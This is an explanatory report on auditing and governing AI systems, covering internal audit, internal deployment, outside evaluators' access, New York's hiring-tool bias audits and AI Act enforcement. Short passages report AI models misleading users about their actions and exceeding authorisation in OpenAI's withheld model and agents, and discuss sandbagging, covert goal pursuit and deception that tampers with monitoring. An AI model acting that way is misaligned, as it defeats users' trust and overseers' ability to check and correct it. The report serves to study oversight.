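Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance (such as who can stop a release). Audits of the model provide the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they cost a lot, need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Governance changes slowly, so findings about it last longer. These ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days. If a company audited its newest model once a year, two out of three models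 could be released and replaced without an audit. They therefore suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, with quick reviews when something important changes.

In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that audits at AI developers extended to company-wide governance. Then, on 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

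- internal controls on its models
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The structure is similar to Commitment 8's, but it includes outside checking as standard. In the text quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the external auditor and the board committee are "independent", but companies need only "empower" the internal team, so a company could probably keep its promise with a team that reports to the head of research.

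The accord is voluntary and, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of 2026, and aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027. It is too early to know whether any of these bodies will change a decision.

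### Models that never leave the company

Internal bodies matter most when nobody outside the organisation can examine an AI system. This can happen during internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. A developer might use its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one, months before customers get access or without ever selling it. The model may have fewer safeguards than a public version and more access to the company's own systems.

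Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A model that helps build its successors could covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend, and gain access and resources. A company could also use AI to speed up its own research so much that it accumulates great power before governments notice. Both scenarios were speculative when they wrote.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that using AI in-house creates none of the outside evidence that a public product does, such as complaints, press reports and independent tests. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

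It is also unclear how far the law covers AI that a company uses only internally. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, once they apply, even if it never sells a copy. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act applies to an advanced general-purpose model that stays inside its developer, and gives arguments on both sides. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research and testing before release, and a developer could describe almost any in-house use as research. However, a model that does a company's routine programming every day is no longer just being tested. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the EU and the United States, and found that in most of them, references to deploying a system could be read as covering internal use.

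Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to safety measures throughout a model's life, but they don't have to give the AI Office a full report on the model until they place it on the market. If they never place it on the market, they might never have to submit that report.

Stix and colleagues propose that, before deploying a model internally, a company should test it for covert misbehaviour and decide which staff may use it and for what. Two new bodies, an oversight board and a dedicated team, would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also share a description of the model, its test results and its safeguards with selected staff and government agencies, and agree emergency plans with governments. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues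 (2026) give more detail on disclosure. They want developers to report on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, partly in public documents and partly in private reports to regulators.

The proposed board would have a major advantage over an outside regulator because it could stop a model before anyone in the company relied on it. But the company would appoint the board, and the proposal is still only a prototype.

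### Can a company check itself?

The main arguments for internal checking are access and timing. An internal auditor can read the code, look through the incident records and interview the engineers while the design can still change, when adding a second CV layout to the training data takes little work. The firm can also act on the auditor's findings without waiting for an authority to order it.

For example, OpenAI decided in September 2026 to withhold a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of evidence that only insiders had. *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that the company's internal tests found the model too willing, by OpenAI's standards, to mislead users about its actions and to go beyond what they had asked for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told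 CBS News that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

The case does not show that internal checks would have been enough without outside pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due at the White House. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and had paused training of its most advanced models. None of these reports identifies a board or committee that made the decision.

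Many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release, so a check before release could not have caught them. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether or not it plans to release the model, and described an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

The main objection to internal checking is that the checkers depend on the company they check. An auditor who delays a profitable release may damage her career, and a red team that reports to the head of product may come to search less thoroughly for problems. Schuett, who argues for internal audit, accepts that senior management can capture it. The company also decides what to tell outsiders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

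Defenders reply that companies can protect an internal auditor's independence. The auditor can report to the board, which can also control her budget and decide whether to dismiss her. A company can also hire outside specialists to work under an internal head of audit. Gomez and colleagues favour this arrangement because it combines flexible access with some outside credibility. Giving more people access to a model's inner workings makes leaks more likely, but the company can let each auditor see only certain material, or see it only in a secure room for a fixed time.

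Some evidence from other industries supports this reply. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place, and Schuett found no earlier study of the benefits and limits of internal audit at developers of advanced AI.

The reply is convincing about reporting lines, since an auditor whom the head of product cannot dismiss is much better placed to criticise the product. It is weaker on the conflict of interest, because the board also answers for the company's success and may want the release as much as the managers do. It does not address selective disclosure. The company can share even an excellent audit report with the board alone, and a rejected applicant would never learn that it existed.

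An internal body also has to be in place before it can object to an AI tool. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, reported that some firms had started using AI tools before settling who was responsible for them. According to National Law Review's summary, *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate risks or challenge decisions when risks emerged, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The summary does not name or count the firms, so it does not show how common the problem is.

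## Which outside auditors and evaluators can check it, and with what access?

A rejected applicant has more reason to believe an audit of the ranking tool if the auditor does not work for the firm that sells the tool. Many kinds of outsiders check AI systems, from audit firms to journalists. Unlike the public authorities that enforce the AI Act, the outsiders described here cannot force a company to hand anything over. They rely on what the company agrees to show them, what anyone can see or buy, and what other people tell them.

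### What each kind of outsider can find

| Outsider | Usual way in | What it is best placed to find |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial auditor or assurance firm | A contract with the software firm or the employer | Gaps between groups in confidential records of real applications |
| Non-profit evaluator | An agreement with a developer, or the public product | Dangerous or deceptive behaviour in the general-purpose model behind a product |
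| Government AI institute, working by agreement | Early access to a model before release | Risks that people can recognise only with secret information, such as help with weapons |
| Academics | Public products and documents, with many helpers | Patterns across hundreds of employers |
| Journalists | Applicants, employees and leaked documents | Faults that a company knows about and keeps quiet |
| Civil society groups | Complaints, surveys and public records | Harms that many applicants share but no company has looked for |

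Government institutes have had some of the best access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe tests in which British and American institutes saw internal documents or a model's written reasoning. Most other evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers at the end of 2025, and developers sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used. Non-profits have occasionally gone further, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

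Journalists can investigate an AI system without the developer's permission. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, described a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". One case shows that this fault can occur, but an auditor would need access to many tools to find out how common it is.

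### From queries to training data

With *black-box access*, an evaluator can only submit inputs and see the outputs. She could test the ranking tool with paired CVs to find out whether it treats certain first names differently, but not why. For the most advanced models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that safety filters can hide what a model can do, and that query caps can leave too few results for a reliable conclusion.

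Deeper access covers the model's internals, including its weights (the values set by training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. The probabilities help testers find rare failures. Suppose a chatbot should answer "yes" when applicants ask whether they may apply after a career break, but answers "no" once in 10,000 tries. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once. If she could read the probabilities, she would see the 0.01% chance of a "no" with a single query. The method works less well for long answers, because a model can express the same thing in many ways.

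Access to a model's internals can also help an evaluator investigate *sandbagging*, in which the model deliberately does badly on a test. The model's answers alone might look exactly like those of a weaker model.

An evaluator with access to documents, staff and training data can answer questions about what the company did and knew. Suppose the firm claims that, before training, it removed all the applications from one employer with a record of discrimination. Queries cannot settle this, because two tools could give every test CV the same score even if the firm had trained only one of them on those applications. Odd scores or the model's weights might raise a suspicion, but the weights do not contain a list of the training CVs. The auditor needs the training data, the records of the training run, and evidence that both belong to the version on sale. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued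 for access beyond queries in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

An auditor's contract should specify the access she will get, because common labels such as "grey-box" are ambiguous. *Expanding External Access* uses the term for access that includes activations and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and records of the tools an AI agent has used, but not to the model's internals. An employer that bought the ranking tool might have this second kind of access.

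Outside access also increases the risk of leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments. These prevent the auditor from copying the model, and the company from seeing the test questions and training the model to answer them. Trials of one such system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only small models that were not in commercial use.

### Audit and assurance

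Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit from assurance in three ways:

- An audit examines a system's outcomes. Assurance also examines the process that led to them.
- An audit mostly takes place after release, while assurance continues throughout the system's life.
- An audit looks for failures to comply and tends to be punitive. Assurance is meant to help the organisation improve.

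An auditor of the ranking tool might report that women score three points lower than equally qualified men. Someone providing assurance might have asked during design why the firm was training the tool to predict who got an interview rather than who did the job well. Not everyone separates the two terms this way, and the internal audit procedure that Raji and Smart's team proposed in 2020 covers much of what Kim and colleagues call assurance.

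In their framework, an outside professional first identifies the people responsible for the system, those who use it and those it affects. She interviews them, collects data, code and documents, and rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and outcome. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
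2. She had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The lowest grade is a good idea because it makes a refusal of access visible to anyone who reads the report.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a private firm's document-tagging tool, which the firm had already shut down, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool, but nobody representing the people affected by the housing decisions. Six experts also commented on the framework. Kim and colleagues found that the framework was usable and could identify problems, but they call this evidence exploratory. They had designed the framework themselves, and they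 did not follow either system to see whether their advice improved it.

### Graded assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" to mean how much confidence an audit justifies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for auditing the companies that build the most capable models:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
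| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, output probabilities, a few internal documents, some staff | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some internals, safety and incident records, part of the training data, staff from several departments | Problems in areas she did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
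| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

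The proposal describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 it estimated that level 2 could be ready by mid-year, given investment, while levels 3 and 4 still needed technical research. Some contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from the proposal.

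The levels are useful mainly because they limit what a company can claim after a good audit result. A level 1 audit might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The audit's finding can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives the chatbot a new tool, so the researchers want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change.

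Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This second exception could matter a great deal, because experts are scarce and the company itself does the searching. After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access for further study.

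### New York City's law on hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

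The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool selects applicants, the ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance:

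Selection rate for men = 50/100 = 0.5
Selection rate for women = 40/100 = 0.4
Impact ratio for women = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

For a tool that gives scores, like the ranking tool, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on these metrics, argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the score range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 17 of them are men, women are less than a fifth as likely as men to get an interview, and the published ratio does not show this difference.

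Missing data can matter just as much. In the example where the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, there might be another 25 applicants who did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/125 and their impact ratio 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 65/125 divided by 0.5, or 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these lower and upper limits for published audits, 83% of which lacked the sex or race of some applicants. The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

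Auditors may use invented "test data" if there are too few real applications. The official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires only an explanation of where such data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports. In one case, the auditor had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the audit gave applicants no information about the tool.

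### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this condition. The same ranking tool could need an audit at one employer but not at another, depending on how much weight each gives the score. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the fact that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law or is exempt. Of the 26 employers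 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the city as a whole.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2023 reports were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. These findings are closer than they seem, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. The 2023 reports contained about 30 ratios each. If one ratio in 43 is low and the low ones are spread at random, roughly half of such reports would contain at least one.

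Published audits may also show better results than audits as a whole. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. *Null Compliance* suggests a plausible motive: a bad result could help applicants sue, and lawyers may consider that a greater risk than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation.

### What the Comptroller found

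In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how well New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarizes the main findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

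The hotline failures are serious because enforcement depended largely on complaints. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system was catching them. The low number therefore did not show that employers were complying. The department also made too little use of technical experts elsewhere in the city government.

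The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become stricter with companies in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), another law firm's account, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms. The biggest case it describes, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay. It is too early to say whether employers will face similar pressure over hiring tools.

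### Fees, standards and consequences

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. New York's rules exclude auditors who work for the employer or the software firm, helped to build the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and they found no published audit in which it gave a failing result. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may have withheld the failures, and applicants cannot tell which.

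Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts were fraudulent, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. In other industries, that limit is typically 10% or 15%. This may be workable for hiring tools, which thousands of employers could use, but there are so few frontier developers that Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher. The basic conflict remains under all of these measures as long as the company picks and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone else to pay at the two highest assurance levels, but it is still an open question who that would be.

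Outsiders also lack agreed standards. Even New York's simple ratio, which by definition cannot exceed 1, did so at least once in 54% of the audits in the larger study, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do bad work. Such a body could have corrected the miscalculated ratios but could not have made the median a good measure of bias, so the quality of the standard matters as much as its enforcement. The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 contains no standard and no means of enforcing one.

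Some auditors go beyond the legal minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) presents criteria for New York audits that add governance and risk assessment to the required impact ratios. But an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

A bad audit result has no direct consequence under Local Law 144. Under the official guidance, an employer may keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies. New York State clarified that law in December 2025 by expressly recognising claims based on discriminatory effect, even without intent. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer whose tool has such an effect may be liable unless it can show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory alternative would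 do. A low impact ratio could therefore count against an employer in court, which gives employers a stronger reason not to publish it.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all on one website and keep the old ones. This would make it much harder to hide a bad result, but an employer could still avoid the audit by declaring its tool exempt, so the agency would need to check those declarations too. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notice to applicants instead of audits, and allows evidence of anti-bias testing to be considered in discrimination cases. Employers there will have some incentive to test their tools, but no duty to show applicants the results.

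## What can public authorities find out under the AI Act?

A public authority can examine the ranking tool without the software firm's permission. It can demand documents and data, run its own tests, and order the firm to fix the tool or take it off the market. The AI Act divides these powers among several bodies, and the amendments of July 2026 changed how some of the powers work. For hiring tools, they will matter mainly from December 2027.

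### Who may demand what

| Body | What it supervises | What it may demand | What changed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Most AI systems on sale or in use in its country | Documents, data sets, inspections, and source code under two conditions | The AI Office became the sole supervisor of some systems |
| Authority protecting fundamental rights, such as an equality body | Compliance with the rights laws it enforces | Documents and, if they are not enough, a test | Requests go through the market surveillance authority |
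| Notified body | Some biometric systems and regulated products, before sale | Documents, data sets, further tests and model parameters | A simpler route to designation |
| AI Office | General-purpose AI models and some AI systems | Documents, access to models and systems, inspections | Sole competence over more systems, with detailed powers |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems of EU institutions | The same as a national market surveillance authority | No change to these powers |

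Each country decides which authority will supervise hiring tools. The Act narrows the choice for some other systems, as the European Commission's *Article 74* shows. Financial supervisors normally cover the AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, cover AI for policing, migration and the courts.

The market surveillance authority can demand full access to the firm's documentation, training data and testing data, as far as the authority's task requires. It may obtain this access remotely. A private auditor sees this material only if the firm agrees.

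The authority can obtain the source code if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and has exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient. In many cases this restriction may not hinder the authority much, because a trained model's behaviour depends heavily on its data. But source code can reveal things that are hard to infer from scores, such as a rule that deducts two points for every year without a job.

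Authorities also have general powers under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers products from toys to machinery. They can inspect premises unannounced, acquire samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the AI Act extends these powers to every operator under the Act, including deployers. An authority could therefore ask the employer for its logs and the firm for its test results.

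Article 77 gives equality bodies, which enforce anti-discrimination law, a different way to get information. The original article let them request documentation about Annex III systems and required them to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended version, an equality body asks the market surveillance authority, which must provide the material and, where necessary, obtain it from the firm or the employer. The new wording covers information as well as documents and no longer mentions Annex III. If the material is not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights, the equality body can still ask for a technical test.

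The European Parliament and Council describe this change as a way to improve cooperation. A company will receive fewer overlapping requests, and an equality body with no AI specialists will have a partner that should have some. But the equality body now depends on how quickly the other authority works, and the amended article requires a response "without undue delay" without setting a number of days. Equality bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

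If an EU institution used the ranking tool to recruit its own staff, the European Data Protection Supervisor would be the market surveillance authority. The Supervisor does not have this role for the Court of Justice when it acts in its judicial capacity.

### What the AI Office can examine

Since the amendments, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is a system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The first kind has exceptions, including AI in products covered by Annex I and AI for critical infrastructure, but not AI for hiring.

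This can split the supervision of a single hiring tool. If a large AI developer sells a ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the tool. If a separate software firm builds the tool on the developer's model, the national authority supervises both the firm and the employer, and the AI Office supervises only the model. When a national authority has good reason to suspect a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the office to investigate. The office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

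The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which the amendments spell out. It can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It must reply to a formal decision. During an inspection, officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a judge's permission if national law requires it. The office can also order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it, and preserve data that investigators might need.

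If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €365 million averages €1 million a day, so it could owe up to €50,000 for each day of delay. The AI Office can also accept promises from the company and make them binding. It must publish these decisions, as well as any that find a breach, so outsiders can see some of its work.

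For general-purpose models the AI Office has separate powers, which the amendments left as they were in the 2024 text reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, part of an online archive of AI laws:

- **Article 91** lets it demand the documentation that a model's developer must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
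- **Article 93** lets it request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the office to a risk. A software firm that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the office about the developer, for example for withholding technical information the firm needs. Since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500 notes, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

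### How the firm approves its own tool

Nobody outside the software firm has to examine the ranking tool before its first sale. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, under the rule set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision. The seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The first three steps below come from Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, and the last two from other articles of the Act:

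1. The firm verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation and judges whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plans for post-market monitoring match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
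5. It adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

The firm does not have to run the tool again during these steps and can rely on the tests it had to complete earlier in development. If those tests used only single-column CVs, a careful reviewer might notice the gap in the documentation, but an overworked one could approve the tool anyway. The firm's signature is therefore weak evidence that the tool is accurate. It is more useful afterwards, because the firm cannot easily blame somebody else for a false declaration.

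Biometrics is the exception among the eight areas. A provider of face recognition software, for example, may choose to assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. That authority might later have to investigate a system it approved.

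A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more tests, and run tests itself if the provider's tests are inadequate. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its parameters. The Commission's original proposal would also have given notified bodies the source code, but the final Act does not. If the system passes, the provider receives a certificate, and the notified body periodically audits the quality management system.

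Many Annex I products, such as most medical devices with AI software, already need assessment by a notified body under product law. The same assessment then covers the AI Act's requirements. The amendments let organisations apply once for designation under both sets of rules, where the product law provides for this. Under certain conditions, existing notified bodies can begin assessing AI, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. Where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products, the amendments keep that option, provided that harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the high-risk requirements.

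Providers normally choose and pay their own notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as with private auditors. The amendments partly remove this conflict for systems that the AI Office supervises. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body, but the provider still pays.

The amendments added a list of codes that define what a notified body may assess. The list covers regulated products and three biometric uses but not recruitment, so extending outside assessment to hiring tools would require a new code as well as willing assessors. The Commission can change the list, and it can also require assessment by notified bodies in other Annex III areas. For now, an authority is likely to examine a hiring tool only after the firm has sold it.

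### From a complaint to an order

Suppose an employer rejects a nurse in 2028, and she suspects that the tool lowered her score because she had spent two years caring for a child. She has two rights under the AI Act, both listed in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer replies that she scored 31 out of 100, mostly because of "recent experience", and that the recruiter interviewed nobody who scored below 60.

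Under Article 85, the nurse can complain to the market surveillance authority, as can anyone else with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act, including a trade union or a campaign group. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle her to a decision on her own case. An authority with 400 complaints and three investigators may use hers only as evidence of a wider pattern.

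The authority decides to investigate and first asks when the firm put this model on the market, because an older tool with an unchanged design could be exempt. The firm shows that the first sale was in March 2028. The authority then requests the declaration of conformity, the technical documentation and the test data. The documents look complete, but only 12 of the 600 test CVs contain a career break, which is too few to show whether the tool treats these applicants fairly.

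A test can answer the question more directly. The authority makes two versions of each of 400 CVs, with the same qualifications and total experience, but adds a two-year career break to one version. The version with the break gets a lower score in 300 pairs, a higher score in 60 and the same score in 40. If breaks made no difference, each version should score higher about equally often. A split of 300 to 60 is practically impossible by chance, so the tool penalises career breaks.

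The test does not establish that the tool discriminates against women. To establish that, the authority needs to know how many female and male applicants have such breaks, and whether the employer can justify the penalty. An equality body has more experience with these questions. When a market surveillance authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform and cooperate with the bodies that protect those rights.

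The authority concludes that the firm failed to check its data properly for bias, which Article 10 requires it to do. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool, and gives it no more than 15 working days. Retraining and retesting could easily take longer, so the firm may have to stop supplying the tool in the meantime.

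If the firm does not take adequate action, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the tool in its country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must take suitable action too. If any of them does, the Commission decides. An authority can also demand changes to a tool that meets every requirement of the Act but still poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

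The firm may also face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, so a small firm with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The amendments extended the lower limit to small mid-caps.

None of this gets the nurse an interview or compensation. For those, she would have to bring a separate claim, most likely for discrimination. The authority cannot simply give her the firm's file, because it must protect trade secrets, but its findings could still help her if it publishes them or a court orders disclosure.

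### Transparency for authorities rather than the public

Unlike the nurse, the authority sees the training data. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) argues that the Act deliberately relies on this arrangement, known as *qualified transparency*, a term from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A company discloses normally secret information to a trusted expert body, which must keep it confidential.

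The argument for giving authorities access is that EU law already prohibited many harms from AI, such as discrimination, but companies could use trade secrecy to stop outsiders from finding them. If companies had to publish everything, competitors could copy their products and applicants could learn to manipulate their scores. A body with full access can look for errors and bias while publishing little, which avoids both problems. EU law on trade secrets allows disclosure to public authorities in the public interest, and the AI Act gives the authorities a right to demand it. A firm therefore cannot refuse to give a market surveillance authority its test data merely because it is confidential.

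Access alone is not enough. For qualified transparency to work, Söderlund argues, the body needs three further things:

- **Expertise**, both technical and social. An investigator must understand the model and also why employers would rank applicants by their resemblance to past hires.
- **Independence** from companies and politicians. Söderlund recalls that the US Federal Trade Commission dropped an investigation into Google's search results despite a recommendation to sue, and gave the public only a brief explanation. The European Commission pursued similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.
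- **Sanctions**, because seeing a fault does not by itself make a company correct it.

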